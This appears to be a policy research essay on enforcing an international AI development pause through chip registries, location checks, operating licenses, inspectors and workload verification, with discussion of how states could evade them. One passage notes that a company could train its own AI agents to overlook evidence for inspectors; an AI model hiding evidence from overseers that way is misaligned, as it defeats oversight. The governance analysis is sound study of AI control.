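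Better algorithms make the breakdown point matter more each year, because they let ever smaller sites do the same work. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a run that needs *N* H100-equivalents today will need only 10,000 after

ln(*N* / 10,000) / ln 3 years

Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Epoch AI. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, about 145,000 H100s could do that in 100 days. By the formula, 10,000 H100s could do the same in 100 days after 2.4 years. A run that needs a million H100s today would need only 10,000 after 4.2 years.

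More efficient chips make detection even harder, because satellites and electricity meters detect heat and power rather than computation. If new chips did twice as much work per watt, a 10-megawatt site would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents, and the breakdown point would double. For any pause that also restricts inference, it matters that running a finished model is getting cheaper even faster than training one. The cost of a given level of performance has fallen by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the level.

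### What tracking 98.5% of chips would leave

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. They would find most existing chips by looking for giant data centers and trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, reports that the scenario's authors expect this method to find 98.5% of existing chips, though nobody has tried it.

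The remaining 1.5% of the world's chips is still a large number. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the total sold has grown at the same rate, it rose from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 50 million at the end of 2026.

| World stock (H100-equivalents) | Untracked 1.5% | Multiple of the 10,000 breakdown point | Coverage that would leave only 10,000 |
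|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million (running, end of 2025) | 240,000 | 24 | 99.94% |
| 20 million (sold, end of 2025) | 300,000 | 30 | 99.95% |
| 50 million (sold, end of 2026, projected) | 750,000 | 75 | 99.98% |

No registry will cover 99.98% of chips, and even 98.5% looks ambitious given the smuggling estimate. If 660,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China, a search that found every other chip in the world would still have to find more than half of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5%. China's cooperation would make that easier. Selling these chips is legal there, so their owners have less reason to hide them from their own government than from the US government.

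Some of the 300,000 untracked chips, however, would be broken, in storage, or spread across thousands of offices and universities whose owners neglected to register them. To use them for a large training run, someone would have to gather them in one place, where they would draw about 300 megawatts and be easy to see, or link many small sites over long distances. Linked sites lose time moving data between them, though methods of training across distant sites are improving. A government that wanted to cheat could also have set chips aside deliberately, which would leave the untracked chips much less scattered.

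AI 2040 assumes some cheating. One branch of the scenario includes a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has about 200 million. Astral Codex Ten reports that the authors calculate a project running on the hidden 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, because it would have so little compute. If they are right, the registry only has to keep hidden projects small, and registering 98.5% of chips might be enough. But this estimate assumes that compute is the main limit on progress. If the hidden project could copy better algorithms from the monitored companies, or discover them with the AI models it already had, it would need less time.

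Every month without a registry adds to the number of chips a government would later have to find, and recording a chip when it leaves the factory is far cheaper than looking for it afterward. If sales keep growing at the present rate, the world's stock of compute will double in about nine months, so a government that started recording only new chips today would have half of all compute registered by September 2027 and three quarters by mid-2028. The chips sold before recording began would be a shrinking share of the total, but there would be just as many of them to find.

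## Building location checks and limits into chips

A registry goes out of date whenever someone moves a chip. A function built into the chip could keep the record current by reporting roughly where the chip is, and a stronger function could stop the chip from running without permission. In June 2025, MIRI judged that secure versions of these functions were at least two years away, or mid-2027 at the earliest. Nvidia already offers software that checks where its chips are, but its purpose is to catch smugglers. A pause between rival states needs functions that still work when a government owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory, so Nvidia's software doesn't show that MIRI was too pessimistic.

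### How a chip reports its location

GPS works badly for this. Its signals often can't get through the walls of a data center, and an operator can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The usual proposal is to time how long the chip takes to answer a message:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number.
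2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered. Because the number was random, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

No signal travels faster than light, so:

greatest distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

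Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur queries a chip and gets an answer 5 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 750 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The chip can't be in mainland China or on the island of Hainan, which is almost 1,900 km from the city. An operator can delay an answer but can't speed it up, so tampering with the timing only makes a chip look farther away. A slow answer proves little, because a busy network also causes delays.

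The method is also imprecise. CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, as export controls require. A pause would also require telling a monitored data center from an unmonitored one in the same city, which the method can't do.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, concludes that the best system would combine timed messages with physical inspections to follow up leads. There could be many leads, because chips also miss checks during maintenance or network faults. If 1% of ten million chips missed a monthly check, someone would have to sort out 100,000 cases. CSET wants a single body to keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and a certified third party to run the servers.

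Money is not much of an obstacle. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That looks low. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. New servers might not be needed, since a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used existing ones that Google provided. Even the highest estimate is a tiny fraction of the cost of a large data center.

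### How an operating license stops a chip

An operating license is a digital permission that a chip needs to run. It differs from an export license, which is a government's permission to ship the chip abroad. CNAS proposed an operating license scheme in 2024, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

In the simplest version of offline licensing, an authority signs a license, a short file that names the chip and sets an expiry date or a maximum number of operations. The chip checks the signature, counts down, and stops when the license runs out unless a new one has arrived. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include offline licensing in their design for a global pause button, along with built-in caps on operations and limits on which chips can work together. They acknowledge that not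 all of these tools are ready to deploy, particularly those that need hardware changes.

Licenses would suit a pause because chips would stop working unless their licenses were renewed. If each license lasts 30 days, the authority can start a pause by refusing to renew, and every chip with the function will stop within 30 days, including chips that nobody can find. Licenses would therefore work better than any other measure against hidden data centers below the breakdown point.

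However, licensing chips one at a time does not cap a training run, because a thousand licensed H100s working together could still reach the draft treaty's limit in about a month. The authority would also have to control how many chips it licenses for the same cluster, or the chips would need a built-in limit on which others they can connect to.

### What firmware can do and what needs a new chip

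Timed location replies are simple enough that a chipmaker could add them after the sale by updating the firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already inside its processors. IAPS estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes a range of checks that a government could introduce in about a year.

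But an operator with something to hide can refuse the update. The chipmaker can respond by withholding support, and a registered chip that never answers gives inspectors a reason to visit. Key theft is harder to deal with. Scher and Thiergart identify it as the main security problem, because anyone who extracts a chip's key can fake the chip's location. A cheating operator could put an ordinary computer near the landmark server and have it answer with the stolen key.

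Operating licenses are harder to add through firmware. The owner has physical control of the chip and a strong incentive to reinstall an old version that doesn't require a license, or to reset the counter. Preventing this requires protected memory and circuits that block old firmware. A chip without them needs a new design, and major design changes usually take two to three years. Any flaw in the finished circuits that firmware can't fix has to wait for another design.

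A separate device could add stronger security to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart describe one design that puts a secure processor beside the AI chip, possibly in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years. Technicians would then have to install the devices. If each technician can fit 50 a day, a team of 100 would need 200 working days for every million chips.

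None of these estimates covers security against a determined state. In a 2025 RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues find that on-chip verification still has unsolved technical problems and that governments may have to replace insecure chips. One of those problems is trust in the supplier. China would want proof that an American-designed chip contains only the functions both sides had agreed on. That requires comparing a scan of the finished chip with its published design, which researchers don't yet know how to do reliably.

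The required level of security can be measured by how much an attack would cost. Suppose a laboratory can extract keys for $10,000 a chip. A smuggler would lose much of the profit, but a government could hide 10,000 chips for $100 million, probably less than it paid for them.

| Route | Chips it reaches | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update for location checks | Existing and new | 6 to 12 months |
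| Separate secure device | Existing and new, one at a time | Up to 2 years to design and test, plus installation |
| New chip design with operating licenses | New only | 2 to 3 years, plus the time to replace old chips |
| Security against a state | Depends on the design | No reliable estimate; mid-2027 at the earliest, by MIRI's judgement |

The steps in the last two rows may have to happen one after the other. If researchers solved the security problems in mid-2027 and chip designers then needed two to three years, the first secure chips would appear between mid-2029 and mid-2030. Designers could save time by starting before the research is finished, at the risk of building in a flaw. In its 2024 proposal, CNAS pointed to existing versions of the technology but warned that they needed hardening against sophisticated attacks. Nvidia has announced nothing since then that provides this hardening.

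### What Nvidia has built

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes how it uses servers' self-reported data and communication delays to check whether chips are at authorized sites. Nvidia will also send people to inspect sites, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

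Since MIRI's forecast, location software has moved from demonstrations to commercial use, and Nvidia can require it by contract without waiting for Congress. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each counted as two or three H100s, they would make up only about half a percent of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement.

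Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it would be looking for violations by its own customers. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company is appointing a compliance chief who will report to both the board and chief executive Jensen Huang. This is a weaker safeguard than the independent operator that CSET recommends.

### How long the law has taken

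Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted rules under which regulators would track chips after their sale and chips without a proper license would not start up. Only the tracking rule has made progress in Congress, through the *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Foster co-sponsored.

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is now the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the act and two other chip bills to the defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales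 of chipmaking equipment. As of 5 December, none of the three chip bills had become law.

The dates after 2026 in this table assume that the defense bill becomes law this month with the deadlines in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June version of the Chip Security Act. The final text could differ.

| Step | Date | Months since introduction |
|---|---|---|
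| Sponsors introduce the House bill | 15 May 2025 | 0 |
| House Foreign Affairs Committee approves it 42–0 | 26 March 2026 | 10 |
| Plan to add it to the Senate defense bill becomes public | July 2026 | 14 |
| Scott agrees | 3 December 2026 | 19 |
| Deadline for Commerce to require basic checks | December 2027 | 31 |
| Deadline for its first report on stronger checks | December 2028 | 43 |
| Latest date for requiring stronger checks, if that report is on time | December 2030 | 67 |

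The basic checks would therefore take 31 months to go from proposal to taking effect, about five times as long as the six months IAPS estimates for the engineering. Opposition to the bill was only part of the cause. A committee approved the bill unanimously in March, according to American Compass, a think tank that supports it, but the bill still needed another eight months and a change in the political mood. In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for chip limits after a spy scandal, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

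Some of the delay comes from the bill itself. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill now allows a year for the basic checks, while the original version allowed 180 days. The Commerce Department could act before the deadline, and Rehman urges Americans to press for that, though he does not claim legal expertise.

The Act would also do less for a pause than its name suggests. Commerce could accept periodic audits or a company's written assurance in place of any function in the chip. The June text does not direct the department to require kill switches or hardware changes, and it exempts chips inside the United States. It lets Commerce record where exported chips are and who uses them, which would be the start of a registry, but doesn't require it to. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) expects the work to take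 ten extra staff and $12 million through 2031. The cost is low, but ten people would be too few to run checks on the world's chips.

Regulators can move faster than Congress. A Commerce Department rule in effect since 19 November 2026 requires an export license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department issued it as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public comments on it, so the department could avoid the kind of consultation that delayed its reporting rule in 2024. Nvidia plans to apply the rule worldwide, Martin reports. The rule gives data centers a reason to keep records of who uses their chips, but it doesn't add anything to the chips.

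### How quickly new chips replace old ones

A function that needs new hardware reaches only the chips made after the change. Suppose the world's stock of chips grows by a factor *g* each year, every new chip has the function, and nobody retires an old one. After *t* years the stock is *g^t* times as large, and the old chips make up *g^(−t)* of it. The share with the function is:

1 − *g^(−t)*

| Yearly growth factor | After one year | After two years | After three years |
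|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 2.3 | 57% | 81% | 92% |
| 2.5 (recent growth in sales, from Epoch AI) | 60% | 84% | 94% |

These percentages understate the problem. If the total grew by a factor of 2.5 each year from the 50 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026, there would be about 310 million two years later, and 260 million of them would have the function. The original 50 million would still exist without it, and they amount to 5,000 times the breakdown point. Their number falls only if owners retire them or governments collect them. If owners scrapped a quarter of the remaining old chips each year, 28 million would be left after two years. Reselling old chips would not reduce their number, and a chip without a lock would be worth more to anyone who planned to cheat.

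The calculation also starts with the first new chip, so it leaves out the time needed to design it. If the design takes two and a half years, the stock of chips without the function would grow in that time to about 490 million H100-equivalents at the current rate, or to about 140 million if growth slowed to a factor of 1.5. The main advantage of firmware is that it can reach chips that owners already have.

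If a pause stopped the production of AI chips, the share of chips that support operating licenses would stay the same unless owners retired old chips. A government that wants to rely on these licenses therefore has to get support for them built into new chips years before it needs them.

Finally, the formula holds only if every new chip has the function. The Chip Security Act would cover only chips that leave the United States, and 28% of the compute added since 2022 is in other countries. If that share stayed the same and every exported chip got the function, coverage after two years would be about 24% instead of 84%.

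### What chipmakers object to

The industry's first objection was that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, notes that trade groups wanted proof at global scale before any mandate, but that nobody had much reason to deploy tracking that widely without one. Nvidia's November announcement largely shows that basic tracking is possible, but not that it can withstand a state's efforts to defeat it.

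Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a better objection, that knowing where a chip is reveals little about how it is used. A chip in Singapore might serve an American cloud company or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This objection holds for a pause, so inspectors would also need to check what chips compute.

Critics also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location function would give attackers a new way in. Nvidia has said that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and that both are bad ideas. Transformer replies that timed location checks require neither. That is a good answer for location checks, which only require a chip to sign a number and send it back, but not for operating licenses,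 which are a kind of kill switch. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could issue licenses to forbidden projects, and anyone who blocked renewals could shut down hospitals and banks along with AI companies. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would make abuse harder but could also let one of them block a pause.

Privacy is less of a problem for location checks because they reveal only a chip's rough location to the landmark server, and none of the data the chip processes. A more precise check would be more useful for a pause but would also reveal more.

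American chipmakers could also lose sales. Foreign customers may not want chips that report back to an American authority, and some could turn to Huawei. Chinese officials have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Supporters, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, reply that tracking could increase exports, because Washington could approve sales it now refuses for fear of smuggling. The June text of the bill would have Commerce consider looser export rules for chips with security functions.

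That reply depends on buyers accepting American oversight in exchange for chips. China is unlikely to accept a function that lets the United States switch off Chinese data centers, and it can design its own chips without it. An agreement could require both countries to build in the same jointly controlled function, but their engineers would first have to agree on a design, and each side would have to let the other examine its chips.

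## Putting inspectors into data centers and AI companies

A government that can't wait for secure chips can send inspectors instead. Inspectors with office passes and read-only accounts could learn what an AI company is doing from existing records and hardware. They would need the companies' cooperation and, under an agreement between the United States and China, the consent of both governments.

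### What whole-lab inspectors would do

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety proposed whole-lab inspection in AI Frontiers in August 2026. It would let inspectors see as much as a company's chief information security officer can. Besides code and messages, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, according to Choussat and Khoja. Giving inspectors access to these records would mostly mean granting permissions.

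An inspector looking for forbidden research might work like this:

1. Sort the jobs on the company's clusters by the compute they use, and start with the largest.
2. Trace each job to the code that launched it and the messages in which staff discussed it.
3. Ask the person responsible what the job is for, and compare the answer with the records.
4. Add up the chip-hours in the logs, and visit the data center if the total is too low for the number of chips there.

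The same access would support more detailed rules. Inspectors could measure how much a model improves during post-training and block its release if it gains too much. They could allow post-training only in approved fields, such as safety, medicine or formally verified code. They could track how much compute a company uses to run its own models internally, and confirm that AI agents can't start training runs without a person's approval. Choussat and Khoja think joint inspections could be enough for many years of delay, which would give engineers time to develop better technical checks.

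A large company produces far more text than inspectors can read, so AI agents would search it and pass suspicious items to them. Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors use either the company's own agents or outside agents they trust. The company's agents seem a poor choice, because a company that wanted to cheat could train them to overlook evidence. Outside agents would have to run on computers inside the company to keep its secrets from leaving.

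### Who would do the work

Choussat and Khoja claim that inspectors could do all this "without needing a single new invention." They are broadly right about companies and data centers that both governments know about. But they don't estimate how many inspectors it would take or explain who would vet them, and the lead time depends mainly on those two things.

Inspecting the companies and data centers would take roughly 300 to 1,100 people. This assumes 20 inspectors for each of five American and five Chinese companies, or 200 people. Keeping one person at a post around the clock takes about five staff, because a week has 168 hours and people take leave, so permanently stationing two inspectors at each of the 86 large data centers that Epoch AI has located would take another 860. If cameras and seals secured the sites between visits, and a team of four spent one week a month at each, about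 90 would be enough for the data centers. China would have to supply most of the data center inspectors, since most of the compute is in the United States.

Few people are qualified to be inspectors. An inspector has to read code to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one, and American inspectors in China would often have to read the accompanying messages in Chinese. Most people with the technical skills work for AI companies. Some might switch jobs, given that nearly 1,400 employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, but a company would hesitate to show its code to someone who could later join a competitor. Barring inspectors from working in the industry for a few years afterward would ease that worry but make recruitment harder.

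Both governments would also have to approve each inspector. The sending government would want a thorough background check, because the other side's intelligence service would have a strong reason to recruit inspectors. In the United States, a top-secret clearance often takes more than six months. The host government would then have to let the inspectors in. The US Food and Drug Administration once had money for 17 more inspectors in China but couldn't place them because Beijing had not issued visas, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Inspection Growth In China Stymied By Visa Issues*.

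Changing American law could take even longer. US export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, so Chinese inspectors might need an exemption before they could look at some of a company's work. A law would probably also have to give them the right to enter private offices. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but international inspectors did not enter private American chemical plants until 2000, because Congress and regulators had to write the rules first.

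### Military and undeclared sites

Choussat and Khoja write about companies and do not discuss military computers. Neither the US nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors read logs on a military base. A government could therefore move a few dozen researchers and a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from an inspected company to a base. Inspectors at the company might notice that the researchers had left but couldn't follow them.

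The two governments could agree to limit the number of chips on military sites and use the registry to enforce the limit. The limit would have to be low, because a thousand H100s are enough to exceed the draft treaty's cap on training, and an existing model could do useful AI research on fewer.

To find undeclared sites, Choussat and Khoja rely on the same methods as a chip registry, and those methods can miss smuggled chips and smaller data centers. Inspectors at AI companies would help a little, because a hidden project needs experienced staff and good algorithms, and both are likely to come from the companies under inspection.

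If a country refused access or later withdrew it, Choussat and Khoja suggest that its rival could fall back on export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. But they warn that retaliatory sabotage could escalate into a wider conflict.

### The trade-secret objection

A Chinese inspector who can read all of OpenAI's code can also learn how to build OpenAI's models. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal such secrets. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on the company's internal chat. A foreign intelligence service can bribe or coerce them, break into the network, or plant spyware in hardware before it reaches the data center. If a country raced ahead, its rival would soon catch up using stolen methods, so in their view inspections would give away few secrets that the country could otherwise have kept.

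This shows that secrets leak, but a spy usually gets fragments, often late. An inspector would see everything as it happened and could ask an engineer to explain it. The damage would be limited as long as the agreement held, because inspectors would stop the rival from using what it had learned to train a stronger model. If the agreement collapsed, the country that had been behind could use all it had learned. Inspections would therefore make leaving more tempting for that country.

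Anthropic, at least, still acts as if it has secrets to protect. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, gave the company a week to hand over METR's unredacted assessment of its research. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

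A company that won't show one report to a committee of an allied parliament is unlikely to show its code to Chinese officials unless the law requires it. Technical checks could eventually reduce how much inspectors need to see, but the inspections that are quickest to set up also expose the most information.

### What AI companies have accepted so far

The closest thing to whole-lab inspection today is Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same kind of ongoing access as employees. Amodei promised in September 2026 to bring them in. They would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

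The first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic announced the deal on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. On 15 October, Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees now have desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require them to redact sensitive details but cannot veto their conclusions.

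These terms are a real improvement. For a review published on 20 October under an older arrangement, METR's staff saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have blocked publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's November assessment drew on 11 weeks of study inside the company. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research (METR, 2026, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

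The first METR staff got employee-like access about a month after Amodei's promise. Anthropic was a willing host and already knew the evaluators. METR had reviewed its risk reports over the previous year, and METR's 11-week study began on 12 August, before the promise.

The evaluators' independence is in doubt. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research center with some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is also too small for the job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Accenture has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic, since no other customer uses Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, on a larger scale. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays for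 Accenture's evaluations and admits that pooled or government money would be better, but that no such funding exists yet.

Anthropic can also turn evaluators away. In September it declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Amodei now wants a law on embedded evaluators, which he made one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

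The rest of the American industry has promised less. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment
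- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding," and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) points out that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave this gap.

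Even a strict audit under the accord would not enforce a pause, because the auditor checks whether a company's own controls work and has no limit on development to enforce. Inspectors from a rival state would have a very different job:

| | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Auditors under the accord | Inspectors from a rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | Probably the company | The rival government, with the host's approval |
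| What they look for | Safety risks and broken commitments | Controls that don't work | Forbidden work, including work the host is hiding |
| Who gets the findings | The public, after redactions | A committee of the company's board | The rival government |
| Who can end their access | Anthropic | The company | The host government, by breaking the agreement |

Anthropic's experiment could still shorten the lead time for government inspectors. The company has had to work out which systems outsiders can use, what they may copy and how to handle disputes over secrets, and it could reuse much of that for a government's inspectors. But the evaluators have not had to deal with a host that is trying to deceive them with a state's help, and no Chinese company appears to have accepted a similar team. Chinese and Western researchers have at least begun to study the problem together. In November, Shih,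 Song and colleagues (2026) used past cooperation between countries to explore how far the US and Chinese governments could verify each other's AI commitments, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*.

### Syria and Iraq: inspectorates built under pressure

Governments have put inspectors into hostile countries much faster than this. In Syria in 2013 and Iraq in 1991, the first teams arrived within days or weeks of the decision:

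| | Syria | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 September 2013 | 3 April 1991 |
| First inspectors at work | 1 October 2013 (4 days) | Mid-May 1991 (6 weeks) |
| First main result | Declared production equipment out of action by 31 October 2013 (5 weeks) | Iraq admits to secret uranium enrichment in July 1991 (3 months) |
| Known chemical weapons | Last declared chemicals leave the country in June 2014 (9 months) | Inspectors finish destroying them in 1994 (about 3 years) |

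Syria agreed to inspections because it feared an attack. After sarin gas killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, negotiated an alternative with Washington, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 27 September the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), set a timetable, and the UN Security Council made it binding in Resolution 2118.

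The OPCW could start four days later because it already had more than a hundred trained inspectors, 16 years of experience and a treaty with detailed procedures. The UN supplied security and logistics. The two organizations planned a joint mission of only about 100 people. Syria had also declared its sites, so inspectors knew where to go.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. It ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, and kept economic sanctions in place until Iraq complied. The International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear inspections with staff it already had. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), covered the rest and borrowed most of its specialists from national governments.

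Iraq cooperated much less than Syria did at first. In late June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from trucks carrying enrichment equipment. The inspectors photographed the trucks, and Iraq admitted to the enrichment program the following month. In September a team found documents about nuclear weapon design, and Iraqi forces held the team in a Baghdad parking lot for four days. Iraq did not admit to an offensive biological weapons program until July 1995, more than four years after the inspections began.

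An AI inspectorate would lack most of what made these missions fast. The United States and its allies could threaten Syria and Iraq with force, but the United States and China can't threaten each other that way at an acceptable risk. No AI treaty sets out inspection procedures, and no agency has a hundred trained AI inspectors ready. A shared emergency could create some of the pressure, but a government would still have to recruit the inspectors beforehand.

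Both cases also show how much harder it is to find what a government hides. Before the Gulf War, the atomic energy agency had regularly inspected declared material at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear center, without discovering the secret program. Syria's government used sarin again in 2017, and after it fell in December 2024, the OPCW suspected that Syria had more than 100 undeclared chemical weapons sites. An AI inspectorate could probably confirm within weeks that known data centers were following the rules and still miss a secret project for years.

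The work would also last longer. Once Syria had destroyed a machine for filling shells, inspectors could move on to the next one. An AI company could resume forbidden training the day after inspectors left, so the inspectors would have to stay as long as the pause lasted.

Iraq's complaint that the inspectors were spying on it was partly true. In early 1999, American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraq. Later that year, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. Whole-lab inspectors would work directly for a rival state, so each side would have good reason to suspect them of spying from the start. An international staff might be easier to accept, but somebody would have to create the organization first.

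Anthropic needed about a month to let in six people it had chosen. The first few dozen inspectors in an American-Chinese system might therefore start one to two months after both governments agreed on the rules, if emergency powers gave them the right to enter. Recruiting and clearing several hundred more would probably take 6 to 12 months. If Congress and regulators had to write the rules through the ordinary process, as they did for chemical plants, full access to American companies could take up to three years.

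## Checking what data centers compute

Inspectors can read an AI company's logs, but the logs contain only what the company chose to record. Workload verification checks those logs against what the chips actually did. It is probably the slowest part of enforcement to build, apart from redesigning the chips. Some of its methods still need research. Once the methods work, engineers have to build equipment that two rival governments trust and install it in hundreds of data centers.

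A strict pause would be very expensive without verification. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, argues that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, and that verification tools would let them restart. David claims no expertise, but the draft treaty takes the same approach to hardware whose use nobody can verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* makes the related argument that spending on verification now widens the choice of agreements later.

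### How training differs from inference

During training, chips across a data center work on one model and constantly exchange large updates to it. During inference, a rack of chips mostly receives and sends text, which uses very little of the capacity of the fast links between racks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on fast ways to verify a pause, puts that capacity at about 400 gigabytes a second. Google processed about 480 trillion tokens (short words or parts of words) a month on roughly 3 million H100-equivalents. At 100 H100-equivalents per rack, each rack handled about 6,000 tokens a second, or about 20 kilobytes a second.

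The simplest check uses this difference. Technicians unplug the fast links and install devices that limit each rack's remaining traffic to, say, 100 kilobytes a second. An update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, takes 2.5 seconds over a fast link but almost four months at the lower speed.

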